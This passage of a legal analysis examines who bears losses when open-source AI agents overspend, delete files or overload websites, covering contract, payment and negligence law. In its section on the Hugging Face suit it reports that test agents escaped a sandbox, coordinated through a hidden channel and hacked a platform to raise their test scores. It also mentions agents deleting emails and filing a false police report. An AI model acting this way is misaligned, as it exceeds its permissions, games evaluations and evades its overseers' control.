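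The user would probably fail on the second condition, because airlines sell €4,200 tickets every day and this one received an ordinary order that didn't mention a limit. That could change if agents identified themselves. Hong (2026), in *"You don't want rogue agents"*, reports that Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy, through which a personal agent identifies itself and obtains the customer's permission. If an agent also passed on its spending limit, an airline that accepted an order for ten times that amount would struggle to claim it didn't know about the limit.

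No EU legislation specifically governs who is bound by a contract that a consumer's AI agent makes, so national contract law applies. The European Law Institute's 2025 model rules on consumers' digital assistants also attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer, but they add design duties, such as giving the consumer a way to stop the assistant from concluding a contract.

Businesses cannot avoid liability by blaming their software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a careless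 false statement that someone relies on, so the case is not a precedent on forming contracts. Air Canada also had far more control over its chatbot than a user has over a downloaded agent. Still, a user who argues that the agent acted on its own is making much the same argument that the tribunal rejected.

The user would be in a similar position with the airline if he had used a human assistant. If he gave the assistant his airline login and card and privately told him to spend no more than €420, the airline could usually enforce a more expensive booking, because it had no way of knowing about the limit. The user could recover the excess from the assistant, who had disobeyed him. With software, he has nobody to sue except the people who made or supplied it.

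### Cancelling the ticket or pleading a mistake

The easiest remedy is a right to cancel without giving a reason. For flights to, from or within the United States, airlines must either let customers who book directly cancel within 24 hours without penalty or hold the fare for that long without payment, if departure is at least a week away. This includes non-refundable tickets. EU consumers can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but the Consumer Rights Directive excludes passenger transport. What the user owes therefore depends more on what the agent bought than on how serious its mistake was. If it had bought a €4,200 sofa, he could have returned it.

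Section 10 of UETA allows an individual to avoid an order that resulted from his own error in dealing with a seller's software, if the software gave him no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The buyer must also report the error promptly, return what he received and have gained no benefit from it. Sellers cannot exclude this right by contract.

The airline would argue that the agent, not the user, made the error. This argument is weak because it would be odd to attribute the purchase to the user but not the mistake that led to it. The airline's better argument is that its website displayed the total before payment. That was an opportunity to correct the price, even though only the agent processed the page.

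Where section 10 does not help, the ordinary law of mistake applies. American courts rarely release a party from a contract over a mistake that only that party made, unless the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Singapore's highest court was similarly strict about automated trades in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). It considered what the programmer knew and intended when writing the trading software, and upheld cryptocurrency sales at about 250 times the market rate.

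German law is more generous. A person who makes a declaration whose content they did not intend can rescind it, but must do so without undue delay and compensate the other side for losses from relying on it. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to a shop that had set a laptop's price at €2,650. Faulty software changed the price to €245 on the shop's website, and the court let the shop rescind a sale at the lower price.

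If the harness corrupted the €420 limit on its way to the model, the purchase case resembles the laptop sale. The case is harder if the model received the right limit and chose the expensive ticket anyway, because the airline could then compare the agent to a buyer who made a bad decision, which is no ground for rescission. The user should therefore send the airline the session log with his notice.

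### When the bank has to refund the payment

JPMorgan Chase executives said on the bank's earnings call of 13 October 2026 that customers could face liability if an agent using their credentials took an unwanted action, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Such a warning does not change what the law requires the bank to refund. The bank said it blocks outside agents it detects using customers' banking credentials, but supports data sharing through open banking providers, which connect to accounts with the customer's authorisation.

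Wells Fargo has put the same idea into its contract. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that from 24 November the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as coming directly from them. The agreement itself, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), deems an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you" and leaves the customer responsible even when an attacker has manipulated the agent's inputs. Customers must also revoke an agent's access themselves, keep proof that they did so and notify the bank.

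Regulation E is the main American rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers from personal accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. But if the consumer gave someone the card or login, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the permission given. The same applies to an agent that spends €4,200 instead of €420. If the agent is only a tool rather than a person, the user initiated the payment himself.

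If an attacker had instead used the ClawJacked flaw to buy the ticket, the payment would have been initiated by someone the user had never given access to his account. The user could then invoke Regulation E, which can limit his liability to as little as $50 if he reports the loss promptly. Wells Fargo's clause on manipulated inputs should not defeat that claim, because federal law does not let consumers waive these rights and the clause applies only "subject to applicable law or regulation". Regulation E does not protect business accounts, so a freelancer who pays for a client's trip from one is in a weaker position.

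In Europe, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) still applies. The EU institutions reached political agreement in November 2025 on a regulation to replace it, but that regulation will take effect only after a transition period. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. For most online payments, the bank must also check the payer's identity with two separate factors and link the approval to the exact amount and recipient. An ordinary European user would therefore see "€4,200" and the airline's name on his phone before any money moved. If he approved the payment without reading those details, he would still have authorised it.

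Banks may skip this check for low-risk card payments, but only up to €500. A €4,200 payment would most likely go through without the user's involvement if he had listed the airline as a trusted recipient or the agent could approve requests on his phone. The bank would then have to prove that he had authorised the payment, and a record that someone used his credentials is not necessarily enough. The bank could argue that he had consented through the agent. It could also argue that he was grossly negligent in giving software control of his approvals, in which case he would bear the whole loss even if he had not authorised the payment.

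The card networks' dispute procedures do not fit the purchase case well. They cover problems such as fraud, undelivered goods and incorrect amounts, but the airline issued a valid ticket at the price it displayed. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard launched programmes that give approved agents their own payment credentials, which should make it easier to prove what a cardholder permitted. These programmes do not help when an agent types a stored card number into an ordinary checkout page. In an interview carried by TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's head of merchant services, asked whether an agent might "hallucinate and buy something we didn't tell it to buy" and said it was unclear who would be responsible for fixing the error. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives Factsheet* (2025) warns that the outcomes of such disputes may vary with the circumstances, which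 raises the risk that consumers absorb the losses.

The method of payment also affects what the user can get back. Under an earlier version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, a customer could not cancel an instant bill payment once it had gone out, even if the amount was wrong, and the recipient did not have to return the money. A refund from the bank does not cancel the debt, so if the contract with the airline is valid, the airline can still demand the €4,200.

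### What remains of the €3,780

The user can also ask the airline to cancel the ticket as a favour. If it does so for a €300 fee, he gets €3,900 back, buys the €420 flight he wanted and has lost €300. A travel credit instead of a refund would be worth less to someone who seldom flies.

| Route | When it works | Loss left to claim |
|---|---|---|
| US 24-hour cancellation | Direct booking at least a week ahead, and the user notices in time | €0 |
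| EU right of withdrawal | Never for a flight | €3,780 |
| Error correction under UETA | The airline's site gave no chance to correct the order | €3,780, since the site showed the price |
| Rescission for mistake in Germany | Prompt notice, and the court accepts the comparison with the laptop sale | The airline's reliance loss, such as €1,000 if it turned away a buyer at that price |
| Refund from the bank | The payment was unauthorised and the airline has no valid contract | €3,780, since neither is true here |
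| Airline's goodwill | The airline agrees | €300 in the example |

The user loses €3,780 if he takes the flight and it is worth €420 to him. If he cannot travel that day, he loses the full €4,200. But courts generally refuse compensation for losses that a claimant could reasonably have avoided. If he knew about the ticket and had 24 hours to cancel it for free but did nothing, he would have little or no claim against the developer, however bad the software was.

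### Whether the user should bear the loss

Between the user and the airline, it is fair for the user to pay. He chose to delegate the booking and would have benefited from the time saved and any bargain the agent found. The airline offered a ticket at a stated price and received an order. If users could disown their agents' purchases, they could return only the bad deals, and sellers would raise prices or refuse to sell to agents.

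Banks can make a similar argument. Bank executives told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that they often cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. A bank that had to refund every overspend would struggle to separate real errors from buyers' regret. But banks can limit what agents do, and most already allow read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. The German bank Scalable Capital lets AI assistants prepare trades, but customers must approve the trades and the assistants cannot make payments.

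The objection is that users cannot judge how reliable an agent is, so choosing to use one does not mean they knowingly accepted the risk. Even Yue, an alignment specialist, could not tell from a successful test that her agent would delete her emails. *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey in which only 35% of consumers would let an agent reach their saved payment credentials, and there is no reason to think that this 35% understand the risk better than the rest.

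Users who cannot judge an agent's reliability can still limit their losses, for example by giving it a prepaid card with €500 on it, so it is reasonable to expect some precautions of them. The objection that users cannot judge reliability remains strong against a company that knows its agent's failure rate and advertises it as ready to shop. It is weaker against a volunteer who published the code for free and warned that it could spend money without asking. The airline knows even less about the agent than the user does, so the user's ignorance is no reason to make the airline pay.

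The user can therefore owe the airline €4,200 and still have a good case for recovering the excess from someone else. Since the Product Liability Directive does not cover his purely economic loss, he would generally have to rely on a contract with an integrator or prove that the developer was careless.

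## Testing a negligence claim against the developer

A user who cannot get his money back from the airline or the bank may turn to the developer. So may a small company if someone else's agent disrupts its booking system. In the United States, neither is likely to win merely by showing that the software caused the loss. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove that the developer was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

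Calo was speaking of AI makers in general. A volunteer has a further argument against liability, because American strict product liability applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products, and someone who posts code in his spare time is not in that business.

A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and compensable damage. In the three invented cases, damage is the element most likely to be missing, and without it the claim fails even if the developer was plainly careless.

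### Whether the developer owes a duty

California law initially favours the claimant. Section 1714(a) of its Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A California Assembly analysis cites a similar rule that everyone must, "without contract", abstain from injuring another's person or property. Under both rules, it is no defence that the software was free or that the developer had never heard of the claimant.

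The duty is weaker when the claim is that the developer failed to act. Publishing a harness that deletes files without asking is an act, but failing to repair an old release is closer to an omission, and courts seldom require anyone to help a stranger. A volunteer who has abandoned a project therefore has a good argument that he need not return to it. This argument is weaker for a developer who learns of a danger and keeps offering the same download.

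The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers of non-profit organisations from personal liability for ordinary negligence in their work for the organisation. It does not excuse gross negligence or protect the organisation itself. An unpaid programmer working for the OpenClaw Foundation could probably rely on it, but the foundation's salaried engineers could not. A hobbyist who publishes an agent under his own name could not rely on it either, because he is not volunteering for a non-profit organisation.

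### What reasonable care might mean

A court asks what a reasonably careful person would have done, and often weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. It does not hold an amateur to a professional's standard. In *Wells v. Cooper* (1958), an English householder had fitted a door handle that came off in a visitor's hand, and the visitor fell. The Court of Appeal asked whether the householder had shown the skill of a reasonably competent amateur carpenter, found that he had, and dismissed the claim. By analogy, a volunteer developer need not test software as thoroughly as a company would, but can't excuse a mistake that any competent hobby programmer would have avoided.

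Courts have little established practice against which to judge an agent developer's conduct. The default settings are the most obvious thing to examine, since most users never change them. Reasonable care probably requires the strongest safeguards for irreversible actions that the user would not expect, such as deleting files outside the agent's working folder. Requiring approval for every action would be excessive, and people who get forty requests a day stop reading them. OpenClaw can be criticized for running commands without asking for approval by default, since this allows irreversible actions the user did not expect, though its developers can reply that users want an agent that works unattended.

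A clear warning helps a developer more in a negligence claim than under the EU directive, where a warning cannot make a defective product safe. A user who has read that the agent can spend money without asking has a weak claim when it does. The warning does not protect outsiders, such as the company with the booking system, because they never see it. Only precautions in the software itself, such as a cap on how many requests the agent may send to one website, can protect them.

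The developer's position changes most when somebody reports a flaw. OpenClaw's team fixed ClawJacked within 24 hours. A court could not expect one person with another job to work that fast, but it could expect him to post a notice on the download page or withdraw the release in the meantime, since either takes only a few minutes.

Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability can discourage leading AI companies from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. An open-source developer whose liability depends on what he knew might similarly close his public bug tracker so that nobody can prove it. Courts can reduce the incentive to do this by also asking what he should have known.

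### Proving carelessness from the accident itself

A claimant may be unable to explain why an agent did what it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to open the "black box" to assign liability. If an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact without examining the vehicle's data.

American and English courts have long allowed such an inference when an accident would not normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled what caused it. The second condition is hard to meet when suing an open-source developer. The maker of a self-driving car chooses its sensors, software and updates, whereas an agent's user may have chosen the model, installed the plug-ins and edited the instructions. If such an agent causes an accident, that suggests somebody was careless, but not necessarily the person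 who wrote the harness. Lior considers frontier labs often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host and deploy models if their choices contributed to the harm.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts go further and adopt a malfunction doctrine similar to one in product liability. Under it, a claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved much like someone committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. The proposal concerns companies that develop the large general-purpose models inside agents. Extending it to harness authors would be hard to justify unless the claimant could first show that the harness, not the model, had malfunctioned.

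### Causation and shared blame

The claimant must show that the loss would not have happened if the developer had taken care. If the claim is that the developer failed to release a fix, this includes showing that the fix would have reached the affected machine. If the user was running a copy from January and never installed updates, a fix published in March would not have prevented the loss.

Courts also ask whether someone else's decision came between the developer's carelessness and the harm. A foreseeable decision usually does not relieve the developer of liability. Users routinely give agents more access than they need, so a developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. The developer has a stronger case for shifting blame to a company that forks the code and removes the approval step, because the original code included the precaution that would have prevented the loss.

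Several people can be at fault for the same loss. Suppose a California court in the stranger case attributes 70% of the fault to the user, 20% to the developer and 10% to the small company, whose booking system lacked a basic safeguard. The company's own fault reduces its recovery from €6,000 to €5,400. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, so the company could collect all €5,400 from the developer, who would then have to pursue the user for €4,200. Many other states limit each defendant's liability to his own share. Joint liability is especially dangerous for a developer who publishes under his real name while the agent's user is anonymous.

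### The economic loss rule

That calculation holds only if the €6,000 is recoverable. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally do not award negligence damages for pure economic loss. The rule stops a buyer from using tort law to get more than a contract promised, and it prevents one careless act from leading to an unlimited number of claims by strangers.

The California Supreme Court applied the rule between strangers in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas storage facility near Los Angeles had leaked for months, thousands of residents had moved out, and local businesses had lost their customers. The businesses could not recover the lost income in negligence, because the leak had not damaged their property. California makes an exception when the defendant's work was intended to affect a particular claimant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the court let a restaurant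 sue a builder for business it lost because of delays in renovating its premises. A harness published for anyone to use is not intended to affect any particular booking company.

English law draws much the same line. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1972), workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting steel. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for four further melts it could not carry out before the power returned.

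The German Civil Code protects listed interests such as health and property against negligence, but a person's general wealth is not on the list. German courts have added a right to run an established business, but it protects only against interference directed at the business itself. French law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to make it good, and the claimant must show that the loss was certain and resulted directly from the fault.

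The result can therefore depend on where the victim is. Courts in the EU normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so a company in Lyon could sue a volunteer in Munich under French law.

| Law | The agent blocks the booking system but damages nothing | The agent destroys booking records, and bookings are lost as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Most US states | No recovery in negligence | Possible, if the court treats the records as property |
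| England | No recovery in negligence | Possible, on the same condition |
| Germany | Usually no recovery | Possible, but whether data count as property is disputed |
| France | Recovery if fault and a direct loss are proved | Recovery on the same terms |

By the same reasoning, the €3,780 in the purchase case is hard to recover from a developer in negligence in almost any country except France and those with similar rules. The freelancer in the deletion case has a stronger claim, because a court might treat the wiped disk as damaged property and award compensation for the lost files as a consequence of that damage.

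Ramakrishnan proposes that American courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. An agent that broke into the booking system to get its user a place might meet that test, but one that overloaded the system by mistake would not, although the company would lose just as much.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

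Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, that defendant may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became section 1714.46, found no defendant who had successfully used the defence that the section now bans. Its example of an attempt was Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The committee also stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their claims. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

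Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text addresses this concern by expressly preserving other defences. A defendant can still present evidence that his conduct did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was at fault.

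An agent's developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, but can still argue that no reasonable programmer would have expected the behaviour, that a plug-in caused it, or that the user ignored an update. The forbidden defence may be hard to distinguish from an argument about foreseeability, because the unpredictability of AI is also evidence about what the developer could foresee. Letting every defendant present one as the other would defeat the purpose of the law. A court will probably ask whether the general kind of harm, such as the deletion of files, was foreseeable, rather than whether anyone could have predicted the exact command.

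The section does not exempt free software, volunteers or non-profits. The words "developed, modified, or used" cover the author of an agent, a company that forks it and the person who runs it. Someone who wrote only a harness might argue that the harness is ordinary software and that the model is the AI. That argument is doubtful, because California defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A model connected to a harness fits that definition better than a model alone.

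### The suit over the Hugging Face breach

The first prominent use of section 1714.46 came on 29 September 2026, when the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the complaint, as summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills without the classifiers (automatic filters) that normally stop high-risk cyber activity. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack to obtain data that would raise their test scores.

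LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law and that its conduct was an unlawful and unfair business practice, but it does not claim negligence. It cites section 1714.46 to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. The section does not presume knowledge, so LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

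LASST wants an injunction and no damages. It bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to dealing with the hack. Hugging Face, which could have claimed compensation as the owner of the systems, is not a party. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The court could dismiss the case because LASST had no right to sue, without deciding anything about section 1714.46. It will also have no reason to interpret that section's ban if OpenAI never blames the agents' autonomy.

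LASST's lawyers also helped file a broader suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies. The complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Both suits seek injunctions, so neither is likely to settle what a developer owes someone who has lost money. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

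Even a win for LASST would be of limited use in a claim against an open-source developer. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of OpenAI as "both the developer and deployer". OpenAI chose the task, switched off the filters and ran the agents on systems it could monitor and shut down. When other people run copies of a published harness, they make those decisions instead of the publisher, who may not know about an attack until it is reported in the news.

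### Three cases about financial code

The closest precedents concern cryptocurrency software that carries out transactions without a bank or broker. Much of it is open source, and people who lost money through it have sued its developers.

#### Tulip Trading v. van der Laan

Tulip Trading, a company associated with the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright, said that hackers had deprived it of the private keys it needed to move bitcoin worth billions of dollars. In England, it sued the developers of four Bitcoin networks, arguing that they had a duty to change the software so that Tulip could regain control of the coins. The developers replied that they were a shifting group of volunteers with no power to make that change.

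The High Court found no arguable case in 2022, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in February 2023. It held that there was a serious issue to be tried on whether the developers owed bitcoin owners fiduciary duties, meaning duties of loyalty such as those a trustee owes a beneficiary. If the developers controlled the code, they were arguably making decisions for people who had entrusted property to it. The court thought these duties might include fixing bugs the developers were told about.

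Tulip dropped its suit before trial, after the High Court found in a separate case in March 2024 that Wright had falsely claimed to be Bitcoin's inventor and had forged documents to support the claim. The earlier decision therefore establishes only that the argument was strong enough to go to trial.

The reasoning about control in Tulip could still matter for agents, because a foundation that signs releases and decides which changes go in has some of the power that Bitcoin's developers were said to have. But a bitcoin owner depends on a network whose participants must all run compatible software, while an agent's user can edit their copy or keep the old version. The small company in the example of harm to a stranger is even less like the bitcoin owner, since it never entrusted anything to the agent's developers.

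#### Risley v. Universal Navigation

Uniswap is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts, programs that carry out a trade automatically when its conditions are met. Between December 2020 and March 2022, Nessa Risley and other investors bought tokens there that turned out to be scams. In one common scheme, the issuer waited for others to buy in, then withdrew the valuable currency that backed the token. The investors could not identify the issuers, so they sued the company behind Uniswap, its chief executive Hayden Adams, a foundation and several venture capital firms.

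Judge Failla dismissed *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2023), comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody had used the car to rob a bank. In *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the federal securities claims, agreeing that it "defies logic" to hold the drafter of a smart contract liable under securities law for a third party's misuse of the platform. The court ruled by summary order, which has no precedential effect, and sent the state-law claims back to the lower court.

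On 2 March 2026 Judge Failla dismissed the state law claims as well, according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims*. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) lists the investors' claims as aiding and abetting fraud, breaches of consumer protection law and unjust enrichment. The court held that running a neutral marketplace is not "substantial assistance" to the fraudsters who use it. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the investors cannot file the claims again.

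An agent's developer will cite *Risley* whenever a user deliberately used the agent to do harm, and should usually win on that point. The case helps much less when the agent chose the harmful action itself. Uniswap's code priced each trade by a fixed formula, as its developers intended, and human fraudsters caused the losses. In the stranger case there may be no human wrongdoer at all. That is closer to Lior's example of a car running a red light than to Failla's example of a bank robbery. The investors also never claimed negligence, so the judges did not have to decide whether the programmers had been careless.

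#### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users and lets them withdraw it to new addresses, which hides where the money came from. Ordinary users value the privacy, but North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen funds. American prosecutors charged Storm in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. He argued that he had written software he could not control once it was running.

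In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge and could not agree on the other two. Judge Failla, who had dismissed the Uniswap case, presided. Later that month a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a new trial on the two undecided charges.

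A criminal verdict does not create a duty to compensate anyone, and few open-source agents are involved in money transmission. The trial is still a useful guide to evidence. Besides the published code, prosecutors pointed to the website Storm's team maintained, the income the team expected and the warnings it had received about criminal users. A claimant suing an agent's developer would look for similar material, especially messages showing that the developer knew of a danger and kept the service running.

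#### What changes when the software exercises judgement

An agent's next action depends on a model that somebody else may have trained, so its developer cannot know in advance what it will do. A smart contract's author can in principle know this, because the contract does the same thing every time its conditions are met. The agent's unpredictability makes it harder to prove that the developer should have foreseen a particular mistake, but easier to argue that he should have built in limits, since he knew he was connecting an unpredictable program to tools that can delete data and make payments. A court that accepts the second argument will look less at the wording of the code and more at which actions it allows without approval.

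### Two volunteers in the stranger case

Suppose a simple flaw in the harness makes it repeat a request immediately and without limit whenever a website returns an error. A user asks his agent to reserve a table, the booking system returns an error, and the agent sends thousands of requests. The system goes down for a weekend, and the company that runs it loses €6,000 in bookings, but none of its records are lost.

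The first volunteer's ignorance of the flaw is not a complete defence, because the test is what a reasonably competent amateur would have noticed. Limiting repeated requests is a familiar practice in programming, so the company can argue that the volunteer should have noticed the flaw. It would not have this argument if the flaw appeared only with a rare combination of model and plug-in that no ordinary test would cover.

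The second volunteer received a report three months earlier, with a log and a proposed fix of a few lines. He read it, did nothing and left the download online. A court would probably find him careless, and perhaps grossly negligent if the report had explained that the flaw could shut down other people's websites. The company would still have to show that the user downloaded the agent after the report or would have installed a fix.

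| Element | Did not know of the flaw | Ignored a report of it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Arguable | Stronger, since he kept distributing a known danger |
| Breach | Doubtful; depends on what ordinary testing would have found | Probable |
| Causation | The flaw must have caused the overload | The same, and a fix or warning must have been able to reach the user |
| Damage | Pure economic loss | Pure economic loss |
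| Likely recovery in most US states, England and Germany | €0 | €0 |
| Possible recovery in France | Up to €6,000 if the court finds fault | Up to €6,000 |

Ignoring the bug report makes breach much easier to prove, but lost bookings are still pure economic loss, not property damage. German law does compensate pure economic loss that someone inflicts intentionally and in a way that offends good morals, and intent can include knowingly accepting that the harm will occur. A volunteer who put off an unwelcome bug report falls well short of that standard unless his messages show that he expected the damage and did not care.

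The company would gain little by suing the user in negligence instead, because the economic loss rule protects him as well. In France it could sue both. If the court reduced its claim by 10% because the booking system had no protection against repeated requests, the second volunteer, who gave the program away, could owe €5,400.

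## Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

In most countries, the volunteer who ignored the bug report owes the booking company nothing, because the company lost only bookings. Yet a fix of a few lines would have saved the company €6,000. Economists who study accident law care less about how the law classifies the loss than about who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. They treat liability as a way of getting that person to take the precaution.

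### The economic theory of prevention

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) treats accident law as efficient when it minimizes the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. In practice this usually means putting the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers call that party the cheapest cost avoider, a term from Calabresi's earlier work on accidents.

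Most harm has at least two causes, so asking who caused it does not identify who could have prevented it most cheaply. In *Bryant v. Lefever* (1879), an English house filled with smoke after the neighbours raised their wall beside its chimney. The Court of Appeal held that the man in the house had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires, but the house would not have filled with smoke without the higher wall either. In the deletion case, the loss occurred because the harness deleted without asking and the user had given it access to the whole disk.

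If people could bargain at no cost, the law's choice of whom to hold liable would hardly affect prevention, because the liable party would pay whoever could prevent the loss more cheaply. This idea, called the Coase theorem, has little direct use here because the people involved with an open-source agent can seldom bargain. A safeguard that costs €80,000 comes to 40 cents for each of 200,000 users, but somebody would have to find them and collect the money, and many would wait for others to pay because everyone gets the safeguard anyway. The booking company could not have bargained with the user, because it had never heard of him before its system went down. When people can't bargain, they can't correct a bad legal rule by private agreement, so the law has to choose the right party in the first place.

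When nobody knows who the cheapest cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can most easily get that party to act. For a packaged agent, this is probably the integrator, which can pay OpenClaw's developers to add a safeguard and require its customers to keep backups. A volunteer has no contract that would allow them to do either.

Judge Learned Hand supplied a test of how much care is enough in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after two men working from a tug had carelessly adjusted her mooring lines. She struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom, and she sank. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help from two tugs that carried pumps. Hand wrote that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends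 on whether its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

The court then divided the loss according to what each precaution could have prevented. The barge's owner recovered in full for the collision, which an attendant could not have stopped, but bore a third of the loss from the sinking. A court could treat a deletion the same way, holding a freelancer without a backup partly responsible for the lost files, but not for the working day he would have spent restoring them anyway.

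Harm also depends on how often people do something, not just how carefully they do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of a careful driver. Under negligence, he is not liable for the accidents that still happen, so he has no legal reason to skip a pointless trip. Under strict liability, he would pay for those accidents and drive less. But the number of accidents also depends on how much pedestrians walk. Shavell proves that no rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentive, because each would have to bear the whole loss.

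An agent's activity level is the number of tasks it runs. The user decides most of this, but the developer's defaults also affect it. For example, OpenClaw's checklist runs every half hour, which gives the agent 48 chances a day to act without a new request.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, uses Shavell's distinction to argue for strict liability for developers of the most advanced models. He argues that if no known precaution would have helped, negligence law cannot hold the developer liable for deciding to release the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as careless, as they have with drugs too harmful for anyone to use. That argument is weaker against a harness developer, since much of the danger comes from the model and the access that other people add later.

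Competition will not necessarily produce safer agents either. In another of Shavell's examples, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell which kitchens are clean. A clean restaurant cannot charge more, so without liability it has no reason to spend money on hygiene. People choosing among free harnesses have much the same problem, because they may know the general risk but cannot tell which harnesses are safer.

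### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 200,000 people have installed an agent. Each has a 0.5% chance per year of a destructive deletion, and the average deletion costs €800. That makes 1,000 deletions and €800,000 of losses a year, or €4 per user.

The developer could add a feature that asks the user to confirm before deleting and lets them undo the deletion. This would cost €80,000 and prevent 70% of the losses. Alternatively, every user could spend an hour on careful set-up. This would prevent 80% of the losses, but each user would spend €30 worth of time to avoid €3.20 of expected loss.

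The comparison so far leaves out the time users spend answering prompts. If prompts appear before every action and take each user an hour a year, the feature costs far more than it saves. Limiting them to irreversible actions might reduce that time to 50 seconds a year.

| Precaution | Total cost in the first year | Losses averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful set-up by every user | €6,000,000 | €640,000 | −€5,360,000 |
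| Confirmation and undo, ignoring users' time | €80,000 | €560,000 | €480,000 |
| The same feature, with prompts for everything | €6,080,000 | €560,000 | −€5,520,000 |
| The same feature, with prompts only for irreversible actions | About €163,000 | €560,000 | About €397,000 |

The feature stops being worthwhile once its approval prompts take each user more than about five minutes a year. At five seconds a prompt, even two prompts a day take about an hour a year. The choice of which actions need approval therefore matters more than the €80,000 cost of programming.

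The result also depends on the probability of a deletion and the number of users. With the shorter prompts, the feature is worthwhile if more than about 0.15% of installations suffer a deletion each year. The published incident reports are not enough to tell whether OpenClaw's rate is higher than that. At the original rate of 0.5%, a project needs about 34,000 users before the feature's benefits exceed its cost, so a court applying Hand's formula could fault a popular project for leaving it out and excuse a hobbyist with 500 users.

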